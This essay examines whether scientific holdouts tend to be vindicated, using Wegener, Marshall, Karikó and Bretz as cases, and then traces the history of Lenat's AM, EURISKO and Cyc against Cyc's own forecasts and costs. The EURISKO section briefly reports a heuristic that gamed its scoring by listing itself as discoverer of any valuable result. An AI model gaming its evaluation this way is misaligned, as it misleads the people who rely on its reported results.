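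This resistance did last for generations. But Wegener died on an expedition in Greenland in 1930, eighteen years after his Frankfurt talk, so it was mostly other people who waited for his theory to be accepted. He was never an outcast. *Nature* gave him a full-page obituary, mainly for his work in meteorology, which had always been how he earned his living.

### Marshall, Warren and the ulcer bacterium

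In 1979 Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's stomach. Most doctors thought stomach acid would stop anything from living there for long. Marshall, a trainee, joined him in 1981 at the suggestion of the hospital's head of gastroenterology. In their study of 100 patients, all 13 with duodenal ulcers carried the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori* (Thagard 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria I*). Marshall concluded that it was the main cause of ulcers and that antibiotics should cure them.

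Marshall formed the unpopular theory that bacteria cause ulcers only in October 1982, from the data. He told Walker, in *The Discovery of The Bacterium Behind 5% of All Cancers*, that he and Warren wanted to know how bacteria could live in a stomach at all, and were not looking for the cause of ulcers. They even took their samples well away from any ulcer.

Gastroenterologists had good evidence for blaming acid. Kimball Atwood, a doctor writing for Science-Based Medicine, points out that lowering stomach acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% with a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, but so did many conditions whose causes doctors thought they understood. The best objection to Marshall was that most people with the bacterium never get an ulcer. The bacterium might be harmless, or might settle in tissue that something else had damaged. He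 and Warren conceded in their 1984 paper that a study like theirs could not prove cause and effect.

Marshall's most famous response was to drink a culture of the bacteria in 1984. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but no ulcer, so the experiment did not meet the objection.

Marshall met real but uneven resistance. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected his report for its 1983 meeting, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submitted. The same year he presented his results in Brussels to specialists in a related group of bacteria, who were interested and went home to look for the organism in their own patients. By 1989 researchers had published well over a hundred papers on the subject. Some of the hostility was also a reaction to Marshall's manner. Walter Peterson, one of the doctors Marshall called the "Acid Mafia", recalled on Good Morning America that Marshall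 "came across as a zealot". Even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting disliked him pushing it before anyone had done the trials.

In a trial that Marshall and his colleagues began in 1985, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the infection and 21% of those who did not. This evidence was more suggestive than conclusive, because it compared patients by whether their infection had cleared rather than by their randomly assigned treatment. Critics also noticed that the treatment included bismuth, which might protect the stomach in some other way. An Austrian group then ran a trial without bismuth. Thagard reports that in their 1993 results, ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only an acid-lowering drug and 2% of those who also took antibiotics.

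In February 1994, eleven years after the first publication, an expert panel convened by NIH recommended antimicrobial drugs for every ulcer patient with *H. pylori* infection. Its statement, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), cites the fall in recurrence as the strongest evidence, but treats the causal link with ulcers as harder to establish than the one with gastritis. The process probably could not have been much quicker, since the trials had to follow patients for a year or more and answer objections one at a time. Many doctors were still prescribing only antacids in 1996.

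The Nobel Prize citation for Marshall and Warren, quoted in the Medical Journal of Australia's *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, praised them for having "challenged prevailing dogmas" with "tenacity and a prepared mind". Researchers had largely dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers by 1954, according to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021), which searched the English-language literature from the decade before. A popular story instead blames Eddy Palmer, a leading American gastroenterologist, for killing a promising theory that year, when he examined 1,180 people and found no stomach bacteria. The theory already had a poor record, as other scientists could not reproduce the early findings. Edward Rosenow, a well-known supporter, blamed bacteria in places such as the teeth and tonsils and recommended removing the infected parts.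 Doctors in 1982 had some reason to think the idea had been fairly tested.

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, fits the legend much better. In 1958 he decided that ulcers were an infection and began treating them with a mixture of antibiotics. He said he had treated 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he asked the Greek government to test his pills on 50 patients and the standard treatment on another 50, but it refused. In 1968 the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, just before Marshall and Warren began working together.

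Atwood, who retells the story from a sympathetic biography, thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly. But Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacteria, and his evidence was little more than patients who said they felt better. Atwood compares him with a promoter of an alternative cancer treatment who had testimonials and political friends and kept asking for a fair trial. Lykoudis also shows that holdouts who were right are not always remembered. He was right about the cause and, it seems, the cure, but hardly anybody outside the history of medicine has heard of him.

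### Karikó and messenger RNA

The Gist's *mRNA vaccines* (2025) says that Karikó once "laboured alone in obscurity", preparing RNA by hand in a borrowed laboratory. This is partly true, since the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995 after years of failing to win grants for her research. But she made the discovery that made her famous later, with Drew Weissman, an immunologist at the same university who shared her 2023 Nobel Prize.

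Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that builds proteins. Karikó claimed that doctors could give patients lab-made mRNA and the patients' own cells would then produce a useful protein. Reviewers objected that enzymes in the body quickly destroy loose mRNA and that it does not easily get into cells. The immune system also reacts to it as if it were a virus, which causes inflammation and shuts down production of the protein the treatment is meant to supply. These objections were all correct, and a grant reviewer in the 1990s could reasonably have concluded that somebody should solve those problems before anyone planned a medicine.

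Other people had also been working on mRNA. *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (UCI News, 2021) quotes Elie Dolgin's history of the field in *Nature*, which describes how Robert Malone made mRNA using a Harvard team's method and put it into fatty droplets that Philip Felgner had developed. Malone did his best-known experiment in 1987. According to the same history, which Low (2021) reposted in *Who Should Get the Nobel Prize For mRNA Covid Vaccine Development?*, much of the basic intellectual property goes back to claims that Felgner, Malone and their colleagues at the company Vical made in 1989.

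RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block. In 2005, Karikó and Weissman reported that replacing some of them with slightly altered versions made the immune system react far less. The altered mRNA also produced more protein. Rey (2023) explains that a 2010 paper traced this increase to an enzyme that normally stops cells from making protein from viral RNA. The altered mRNA activates that enzyme less strongly.

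That was still not enough to make a vaccine. Researchers later found another altered building block, N1-methyl-pseudouridine, which worked better than the original one. They also had to protect the mRNA and get it into cells, which they did by enclosing it in tiny bubbles of fat. *The Academic Basis and Promise of mRNA Vaccines* credits Norbert Pardi, along with Karikó and Weissman, with helping to find this solution. Clinical evidence that such a vaccine could work in people came in 2017, and the large Covid-19 trials of 2020 convinced nearly everyone else.

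The vaccines came fifteen years after the 2005 paper and about thirty years after Karikó first tried to get funding. Much of that time was spent solving the problems that the sceptics had named. Investors also came round well before the pandemic. BioNTech, which later hired Karikó, started in 2008 and Moderna in 2010. In *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, Pederson describes the work as having clear antecedents and also as a striking example of persistence and luck, which is probably the fairest summary.

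### Checking a list of ridiculed scientists

Three well-known cases could be unrepresentative, even of well-known cases. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander did a rough check on a larger number in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017). He examined the first ten entries in Bill Beatty's popular online list of scientists whose colleagues supposedly ridiculed them and later had to admit they were right.

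| Alexander's verdict | Entries |
|---|---|
| Basically right | Hannes Alfvén, J Harlen Bretz |
| Half right | Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, Ernst Chladni |
| Does not fit | Svante Arrhenius, John Logie Baird, Robert Bakker, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, Francis Crick and James Watson, Christian Doppler |

He accepted that astronomers spent thirty years neglecting Alfvén's ideas about electrically charged gas in space, and that geologists scorned Bretz for claiming that a gigantic flood had carved up part of Washington State.

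Chandrasekhar got half a point. Arthur Eddington, the most eminent astronomer in Britain, attacked his theory of collapsing stars in 1935. But Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli privately sided with Chandrasekhar, and he became a fellow of the Royal Society in 1944. Chladni, who argued that meteorites come from space, faced only a few years of disbelief before opinion shifted in his favor.

Bakker, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, is among the rejected entries. He had learned the idea from his professor at Yale, and the phrase "dinosaur renaissance" appeared in *Scientific American* within seven years of his first paper. Arrhenius nearly failed his doctorate for saying that dissolved salts split into charged particles, but he sent the work to leading chemists abroad, and one of them travelled to Sweden to recruit him.

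Counting the halves, that makes three out of ten. Alexander was not a historian, and he relied on short online biographies for some entries, which led to mistakes about Doppler. The mathematician Joseph Petzval attacked Doppler's theory before the Vienna academy in 1852, the year before Doppler died, but Alexander found no sign of opposition and thought Doppler died about as admired as a physicist can be. Alexander also credits Doppler with the test using trumpeters on a train, which the Dutch scientist Christophorus Buys Ballot carried out in 1845.

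He was too generous to Alfvén. Physicists accepted Alfvén's work on magnetic waves in charged gas, and it won him a Nobel Prize in 1970. But the entry credits Alfvén with showing that such gas matters at least as much as gravity in galaxies, which most astronomers still reject. Raising Doppler from zero to half a point and lowering Alfvén from one point to half would leave the total at three.

Alexander was the only judge and checked just ten entries from the start of an alphabetical list, so we can't draw a precise figure from his results. He was also writing in defence of scientific consensus. A more sympathetic reader might have got to five, but would have found it difficult to get to nine. Beatty was trying to collect the best examples he could, so a careful check should have gone better.

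Alexander thought his own community had made the same mistake about the dangers of advanced AI. He and his friends had believed they were defying the experts, but he later found that many prominent researchers agreed with them. He estimated that the worry took about ten years to become mostly accepted in the field. That is encouraging for people who think alignment matters, but researchers can accept that the problem exists without supporting any particular agenda for solving it.

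### What happens to the count

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 holdouts, or 2%, turn out to be right. If only three in ten of those 20 faced resistance that was both long and lonely, the other 14 belong in a different reference class, along with people whose colleagues took a few years to test a surprising claim. Removing those 14 leaves six cases in 986, or about 0.6%. Adding forgotten failures to the count would lower the rate further.

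The same standard has to apply to the failures. Many people who were wrong also had plenty of company, or gave up after three years. If the standard also excludes seven in ten failures, the rate returns to 2%. Removing successes that don't meet the standard therefore does not by itself show that long, lonely persistence succeeds less often than other kinds. It does leave far fewer examples to argue from than people suppose. Someone whose agenda has been unpopular for twenty years also should not cite Marshall as a precedent, because the deciding trials in his case were finished within about a decade.

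The fact that others had similar ideas also weakens the claim that the gains would have come much later without the holdout. Taylor published the idea of moving continents before Wegener did, and the magnetic measurements of the 1950s would have raised the question even if neither had written about it. Marshall later edited a book about earlier researchers, in countries from Italy to China, who had seen stomach bacteria or treated ulcers with antibiotics. Flexible instruments for taking samples from a living patient's stomach became widely available only in the late 1970s, so somebody else would probably have connected the bacteria to ulcers soon. The claim is stronger for Karikó, because few people were working on the immune problem and the 2020 vaccines depended on the solution.

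### When the resistance was real

Scientists don't always change their minds quickly. Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, published his flood hypothesis in 1923. Eastern Washington has dry canyons and abandoned waterfalls cut into hard volcanic rock, along with huge gravel bars, and he argued that an enormous flood had made them in a very short time. Most geologists explained landscapes by slow processes that they could still observe, and a sudden deluge sounded to them like the biblical flood. They also reasonably asked where all the water had come from. When a series of government geologists argued against him at a meeting in Washington, D.C., in 1927, he had no convincing answer.

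Joseph Pardee supplied one. He had studied the remains of a vast lake in Montana that a glacier had once dammed, and in 1942 he described ripples several metres high on its floor that only a tremendous rush of water could have formed. Bretz returned to the field in the 1950s and strengthened his case, and geologists who toured the area in 1965 sent him a telegram saying they now agreed. Beatty lists him as entirely vindicated by the 1950s, which is a little early. Geologists have since revised Bretz's account, and now think the ice dam failed many times, causing dozens of floods.

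Resistance to Bretz lasted around forty years, his critics were leading figures in the field, and he was right about the main point. He could persist because he already had a secure post, and he lived long enough to receive American geology's highest medal in his nineties. Beatty quotes him as saying, "All my enemies are dead, so I have no one to gloat over." Besides hurting his feelings, the resistance gave any young geologist who saw what happened in 1927 good reason to study something else. Private sympathy, such as Chandrasekhar received, does not give anyone a job.

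## Cyc: the theory and the system

Wegener, Marshall, Karikó and Bretz turned out to be right. The usual example of a long project that failed is Cyc, the symbolic AI project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat led from 1984 until he died in 2023. Its staff wrote down common sense for a computer, one fact or rule at a time. Lenat chose this enormous task because two of his earlier programs had started well and then stalled.

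### Programs that ran out of discoveries

Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford described AM, short for Automated Mathematician. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. It kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by the reasons for doing it, and always did the highest-scoring one. A task could produce examples of a concept, a new concept or more tasks. One heuristic favoured extreme cases. Applied to divisors, it led AM to numbers with as few divisors as possible, and so to the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

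Lenat helped AM by regularly stopping it to inspect the results and by supplying the familiar names of concepts he recognised. He did not publish the code, and in 1984 Ritchie and Hanna complained that his descriptions were too vague to show which parts of the program produced its results. Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls asking Lenat in the early 1980s what he had put in and what he had got out, and coming away unconvinced.

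Then the program stopped making interesting discoveries. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. With H heuristics and D discoveries, counting the contributions both ways gives 24D = 24H, so D is about equal to H. A program that cannot add to its heuristics will therefore run out of interesting things to find. Lenat added heuristics by hand, but the improvement never lasted.

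His next program, EURISKO, could invent and revise its own heuristics. In 1981 he used it to enter a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players design battle fleets on a fixed budget. Most opponents brought about twenty large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won, and EURISKO won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit because he had reviewed the program's output every morning and thrown out the bad heuristics. The runner-up in 1981 had reached much the same design without EURISKO.

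In one odd failure, one of EURISKO's heuristics got nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any valuable result. The program also eventually stopped producing new ideas, because its supply of heuristics for finding new heuristics was limited too.

Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they can borrow ideas from everything else they know. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the first published plan for the project, gives the example of a doctor who thinks of a disease as an enemy to contain. A program with enough knowledge of both medicine and war could detect that a military rule about using infiltrators had no medical counterpart, and suggest one.

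The idea that common sense would help was a guess. AM and EURISKO showed that a stock of heuristics runs out, but neither program had much common sense, so they could not show that adding it would help. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown had offered another explanation for the programs' limits. AM wrote its concepts in the programming language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to a Lisp function often produces another meaningful function, while the same kind of change to a heuristic usually produces nonsense. If that was the main problem, adding a million facts about everyday life would not obviously fix it.

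### Priming the knowledge pump

The other reason for Cyc was the weakness of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists in one narrow field. They could do impressive work within that field but make absurd mistakes just outside it. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), written at Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the project, repeats a story about a program for diagnosing skin diseases. In the story, someone answered the program's questions about a 1969 Chevrolet with reddish-brown spots, and it diagnosed measles.

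Lenat and colleagues gave an example of how general knowledge might help. Suppose a medical program has the rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. The rule needs exceptions, and programmers usually added them one at a time, after the program made a mistake. But a program that already had general rules about conversation and memory could work out many of the exceptions itself, such as when the patient misunderstood the question, remembered wrongly or didn't want to tell the truth.

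Letting the machine read all this for itself would have been much easier, but reading already takes common sense. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) compares "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence ending in "because they advocated violence". The grammar is identical, but "they" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second, and a reader needs to know something about both groups to see why. Writers also rarely state what everyone knows, such as the fact that dead people stay dead.

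So the plan had three stages:

1. People enter common knowledge by hand.
2. The program uses that knowledge to read text and hold conversations, which add to what it has.
3. When it has caught up with what people know, it makes new discoveries by experiment.

According to Panton and colleagues, the project's founders expected each stage to take ten years and between 200 and 1,000 person-years of work. Lenat compared the first stage to priming a pump, which means pouring in water by hand so that the pump can start drawing its own. The stage would be complete when reading could replace most of the entry by hand.

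Let h be the time it takes a person to write one assertion, which is Cyc's term for a single fact or rule in its logical language. Let r(K) be the time it takes to check and correct an assertion that the program has drawn from text when it already holds K assertions. Adding knowledge from text takes less time than writing it by hand once r(K) < h. Lenat had good reason to expect r(K) to fall as K grows, since people also learn most easily about things close to what they already know. But r(K) could still level off above h if every new subject needs its own background knowledge, or it could fall below h only after more assertions than people could feasibly write. Lenat estimated that about a million assertions would be enough to start, with reading and learning taking over from the mid-1990s.

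The 1985 plan was to begin with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. A staff of ten to fifty would then add the other 30,000 or so, mostly by copying the entry for a similar article and changing the details. The first article was on coke, the fuel made from coal. Most of the work was writing down facts the article left unstated, for example that half a lump of coke is still coke, that a process such as heating starts and later stops, and that nobody would make coke unless it was worth more than the coal. The team was surprised by how many of these facts concerned economics and human motives. The project later concentrated on what encyclopedias leave out, which Lenat called the white space in documents.

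### From English to logic

At first Cyc stored its knowledge in frames, which are like index cards with labelled slots. A card for coke might have a slot for colour containing "grey". Frames work for simple properties but are awkward for statements that relate three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or statements about what somebody believes.

It also cannot easily express the difference between "every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother", an example from Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus near the end of his life. All Swedes have the same king, but they do not all have the same mother. In logic, with x and y standing for people and y limited to Swedes, the two statements are

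∃x ∀y king(x, y)

∀y ∃x mother(x, y)

The first line reads "there is an x such that, for every y, x is the king of y". The second reads "for every y, there is an x such that x is the mother of y", which allows a different mother for each Swede.

By the late 1980s, the team had therefore moved to a logical language called CycL. Suppose that Ruth has a daughter, Ada. Leaving out some punctuation, that fact looks like this in CycL:

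(daughter Ruth Ada)

The rule that people love their children is

(implies (and (isa ?X Person) (parent ?X ?Y)) (loves ?X ?Y))

The names with question marks are variables. For any X and Y, if X is a person and a parent of Y, then X loves Y. One such rule can replace a huge number of separate facts. For example, the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing make about 50 million pairs, too many to enter facts such as "a moose is not a mouse" one by one. Lenat and Marcus explain that Cyc's builders instead linked it to the biological classification of species and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

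Lenat and Marcus also work through an inference. Suppose that Ruth sees Ada take her first step. Is Ruth smiling? The program assumes that the answer is no and looks for a contradiction:

1. Assume that Ruth is not smiling.
2. Ada is Ruth's daughter, and a person's daughter is one of their children, so Ada is Ruth's child.
3. People love their children, so Ruth loves Ada.
4. People who see an event know who is doing what, so Ruth knows that Ada is walking.
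5. Ada has never walked before, and taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
6. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so Ruth is happy.
7. People smile when something makes them happy, so Ruth is smiling. This contradicts the assumption in the first step, so the answer is yes.

The list of steps also explains the answer, and anyone who doubts the answer can look for the faulty step. This was one of Cyc's attractions, and Lenat was still recommending it in 2023 as something language models lacked.

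But the conclusion depends on the rules, and most of them have exceptions. If an argument uses six rules that each hold 95% of the time, and the exceptions are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.95⁶, about 74%. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step used a separate rule that held 99% of the time, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. The conclusion may be true even if a rule fails, but a long chain of sensible steps is weaker evidence for it than it appears to be.

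### Penguins and vampires

In Cyc's early years, each assertion had a number for how certain it was. The team gave this up because, as Lenat explains, dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Most assertions are now true by default, meaning they hold unless there is a good reason to think otherwise.

Suppose Cyc contains the rule that birds fly and the fact that Pingu is a bird. It follows by default that Pingu flies. Then somebody adds that Pingu is a penguin and that penguins do not fly. In ordinary logic, new information never removes an old conclusion, so Pingu would both fly and not fly. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, even one that has nothing to do with birds. Cyc instead compares the arguments for and against Pingu flying. The rule about penguins is more specific than the rule about birds, so it takes precedence, and Cyc concludes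 that Pingu does not fly.

Some assertions, such as "all dogs are mammals", allow no exceptions. Panton and colleagues list five possible values for a statement: true without exception, true by default, unknown, false by default and false without exception.

Defaults cannot deal with every conflict. Panton and colleagues imagine a child who asks who Dracula is, and the father says he is a vampire. The child then asks whether vampires really exist, and the father says no. Both answers are right, because the first is about stories and the second is about the world. Cyc handles this by placing each assertion in a microtheory, which is a context with its own assumptions. Assertions must be consistent within a microtheory but can contradict those in another. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories, with specialised ones inheriting from more general ones.

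Microtheories also save work. One assumes ordinary temperatures and pressures, so "fluorine is a gas" does not need to repeat those conditions. The program can also ignore microtheories that are irrelevant to a question. But moving a statement between contexts takes care. "You can see people's noses" assumes some light, so it should not carry over to a microtheory about total darkness. Even a trained specialist could take several minutes to find the right place for a new assertion, which is a long time when there are millions to enter.

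### Expressive, fast and complete

The designer of a system of this kind would like a language expressive enough for whatever people want to say, and inference that is both fast and complete, but no system can have all three in full. Inference is complete if the program will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from what is in the system.

Part of the reason is that searches grow very quickly. If ten rules could apply at each step, there are ten billion possible chains of ten steps, and Cyc had far more than ten rules. The other part is that logic has proven limits. First-order logic, which has variables and words like "every" and "some", has complete methods of inference, but no method can always determine that a statement does not follow. A search that has found nothing after a week may be about to succeed or may run for ever. Full higher-order logic, which also allows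 general statements about properties and relations, has no complete method of inference.

Most builders of symbolic systems used a simpler language for speed. Lenat thought a simpler language would rule out too much of what people say, so he kept a more expressive one and gave up completeness. So when Cyc fails to find an answer, the answer may still be yes.

Speed was still a problem, so Cyc's developers stored the same knowledge in several forms and added specialised modules, each of which handles one kind of problem quickly. One module handles relations that form chains, such as Austin being in Texas, Texas being in the United States, and so on up to the Milky Way. A general reasoner would have to follow the chain link by link, but this module works out all the combinations in advance, so it can answer "Is Austin in the Milky Way?" in one step. Another module solves quadratic equations,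 and another balances chemical equations. The modules take turns, starting with the most efficient one that can make progress, until they solve the problem or run out of time.

The staff wrote many of these modules because Cyc got the right answers too slowly. They showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how the experts avoided all those steps, and wrote a module that used the same shortcut. Cyc had 20 such modules by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

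The general reasoner remained as a last resort for anything the modules could not solve. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat admits that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. The team had quietly switched it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect he reports is that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This was a harsh test, because the general reasoner received only the problems that everything else had failed to solve, but zero successes in a million is still remarkable. The result also bears on the original theory. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues had assumed that AI researchers already "understood enough about representation and inference to tackle this project", and that most of the remaining work was entering the knowledge. The team then had to replace the representation, and never found a general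 method of inference that was fast enough to use. Cyc could combine knowledge from many subjects, which ordinary expert systems could not, but its speed came from shortcuts that people had worked out one problem at a time, much as they had for expert systems.

### A sensible bet in 1984

None of this was obvious at the start. Expert systems were AI's main commercial success, and their users could see that they were brittle. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, wrote in 1983 that extending the understanding of common-sense facts and methods was "the key problem facing artificial intelligence". Logic was the standard approach to it. Lenat got his funding from MCC, a Texas research consortium set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which relied on similar methods.

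The alternatives looked poor. There was little digital text by later standards, and the 1985 plan described even an online encyclopedia as of little use, because no program could get much out of raw text. Computers were also weak. While writing AM, Lenat had repeatedly changed how the program stored its concepts to free a few hundred cells of memory. The paper that made backpropagation popular did not appear until 1986, and any machine he could have bought was far too weak for a network like the one that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

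Lenat's argument that machines could not pick up common sense by reading looks much weaker now. Wolfram suspects that language models could generate a great many of the statements people typed into Cyc, though perhaps less reliably than a system built on logic. But in 1984 nobody had a program that could learn common sense by reading, and waiting for one would have been a weak research plan.

Many of Lenat's colleagues were enthusiastic about machine learning and programs that understood language, but he thought neither would get far without a large stock of knowledge to start from. He later wrote that he and Mary Shepherd, who began the work with him, knew they had little chance of success but saw no alternative. Other researchers would have recognised their methods, though few would have committed to decades of entering knowledge by hand. Marvin Minsky, who had little patience with most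 AI research, seemed to Wolfram to regard Cyc as one of the few projects that made sense, despite his doubts about the technical details.

By 1995 Lenat was describing the rest of the world as disillusioned with symbolic AI, just as his own hopes for language and learning were rising. Most AI research later shifted to deep learning. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Cyc's aims, calls the system's reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests that keeping it closed may have been part of the reason.

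Cyc therefore became a holdout around the early 1990s without changing its basic approach. In 1984 the holdouts were neural network researchers, and a cautious funder choosing between them and Lenat would probably have chosen Lenat.

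## Cyc: forty years of forecasts and results

Lenat said when he expected Cyc to succeed and how much knowledge it would have to contain first, so readers can compare the project with its own plans. Many researchers with long projects never make such forecasts.

| Year | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff would encode 400 varied encyclopedia articles by 1988 and the other 30,000 or so by 1993. Products would follow later in the 1990s. | The team stopped working through the encyclopedia, replaced the language in which it stored knowledge and entered much of the material again. |
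| 1990 | The project was on schedule, and reading would start to take over from entry by hand in about 1995. | In 1995 Cyc had about a million assertions in its new language, and people were still entering more by hand. |
| 1995 | Hopes were "very high" for language understanding and machine learning within ten years. | In 2006 Cycorp's researchers reported that a system for turning English into logic was right about half the time. |
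| 2001 | Volunteers on the internet would add 10 million assertions in 2002. Cyc would match a typical person, at 100 million, by 2007. By about 2011 it would have learned all that people know and would go on to experiments. | Cyc had about 30 million assertions in 2022 and was not running experiments. |
| 2016 | Cyc's general knowledge was essentially done, and most of what remained was specialist. | In 2023 people were still checking every new assertion by hand. |

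The 1985 schedule was based on the team's estimate that one person could encode a paragraph a day. Most of the 30,000 articles were one paragraph long, so at 200 working days a year the work would take 150 person-years. Each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts at the time, but Lenat and his co-authors expected this to fall to about one concept for every ten articles. They also wrote that it would be time to rethink the entire project if they could not encode an example of each type of knowledge within a few years. These were good tests, but nobody could count new concepts per article once the team had stopped working through the encyclopedia.

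Lenat's estimates of the knowledge Cyc needed also grew. In 1986 he estimated that the whole job would take at least 250,000 rules. In 1991 he spoke of 10 million to get reading started, though his 1995 article put that number at one million. By 2001 he wanted 100 million to match a typical person. These are not all estimates of the same thing, but Cyc passed the first three and still could not learn by reading. In 2015, when Cyc had about 15 million assertions, Lenat said that the knowledge pump was 95% primed.

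In a 1991 paper, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, collected several rough estimates that a finished system would need about a million concepts. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Minsky multiplied 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21 by four new concepts an hour, although 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, including sleep. Another estimate was the square root of a trillion, based on the assumption that the brain has a trillion cells and each handles a single step between two concepts. None of these estimates came from measuring how much a reader needs to know. Their agreement is not very reassuring, because with assumptions this loose it is easy to adjust them until the answer looks right.

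Later accounts make the plan sound longer-term than it was. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary that circulated on a mailing list for researchers in the field, says he knew the project could take decades, "perhaps centuries". That may have been his private view, but his public forecasts were usually for about ten years or less. Even on the slower schedule that Panton and colleagues gave in 2006, which allowed ten years for each stage, Cyc should have used reading to catch up with human knowledge by about 2004.

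### What an assertion cost

The usual figures for Cyc's size come from an essay by Yuxi Liu. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the totals as about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Cycorp does not publish accounts, so Liu compiled the numbers in a spreadsheet from papers, talks and news reports. The totals are reasonable estimates, though some of the source material is promotional. Cycorp's website gives higher cost figures of $100 million in the first decade alone and "hundreds of millions" overall.

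Dividing the money by the assertions gives very different answers for the early years, depending on whose figures one uses.

| Figures used | Spending | Assertions | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat's "person-century" of work by 1995, at $100,000 a person-year | $10 million | 1 million | $10 |
| Totals reported in about 2002 | $60 million | 1.5 million | $40 |
| Cycorp's figure for the first decade | $100 million | 1 million | $100 |
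| Liu's totals for the whole project | $200 million | 30 million | $6.67 |

Liu also estimates that an assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. Those rates alone can't produce an average of $6.67, which is higher than both, but the cost probably did fall a great deal.

A sevenfold fall could mean that Cyc had begun to teach itself, but there are more ordinary explanations. The classic finding in aircraft manufacturing is that the labour needed for each plane drops by about 20% whenever total output doubles, because people get better at the work. Going from one million assertions to 30 million takes almost five doublings, so at the same rate of improvement the cost would fall to about a third.

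The assertions also changed. In the early years, the team needed about 80 minutes for a rule, including the time to work it out and test it. Cycorp later built a database about terrorism, and a specialist with a little training could fill in forms for it at up to 100 assertions an hour, or one every 36 seconds (0.6 minutes). Suppose that 10% of new assertions are general rules and the rest are simple facts. The average time is then

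0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 8.5 minutes

If the share of general rules drops to 1%, the average is

0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 0.6 ≈ 1.4 minutes

The shares are invented, but the point does not depend on them. An assertion now costs about a sixth as much, even though nobody is working faster and the program has learned nothing.

Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring. One general rule about occupations saved the staff from writing about a million specific assertions, such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A worse design would have given Cyc more assertions at a lower average cost.

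According to Lenat and Marcus's 2023 paper, a person still checked each assertion for accuracy, generality and the right context before it was added to Cyc. Cyc's growth therefore still depended on how many people were available to do the checking, which would not have been the case if it had been teaching itself.

### What customers bought

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc's commercial launch through a company called Lucid. Lenat attributed the timing partly to "the doneness of Cyc". Lucid was developing a personal assistant meant to make fewer foolish mistakes than Siri, and was working with banks to detect insider trading. In one case, Cyc used an organisational chart to work out that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and inferred that they knew each other. This inference does use common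 sense, but a programmer looking for insider trading could have quickly written the same rule.

Cyc's work for the Cleveland Clinic is better documented. From about 2007 it helped heart researchers find patients for their studies. A researcher typed a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and Cyc suggested pieces of a formal query for the researcher to choose and combine. Lenat later said the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about half a percent of Cyc's total, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in its answers were in Cyc before the project.

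That is probably the best evidence for Lenat's belief that broad knowledge makes each new subject easier to add. But any system that reasons about dates, body parts and the order of events will use the same general rules repeatedly. We can't tell from the 95% figure how many of the other 24 million or so assertions made a difference, or whether a few thousand well-chosen rules would have done as well. By 2012 Cyc was one part of a larger system at the clinic. That system stored 120 million facts in a simple format that Lenat had long thought too limited.

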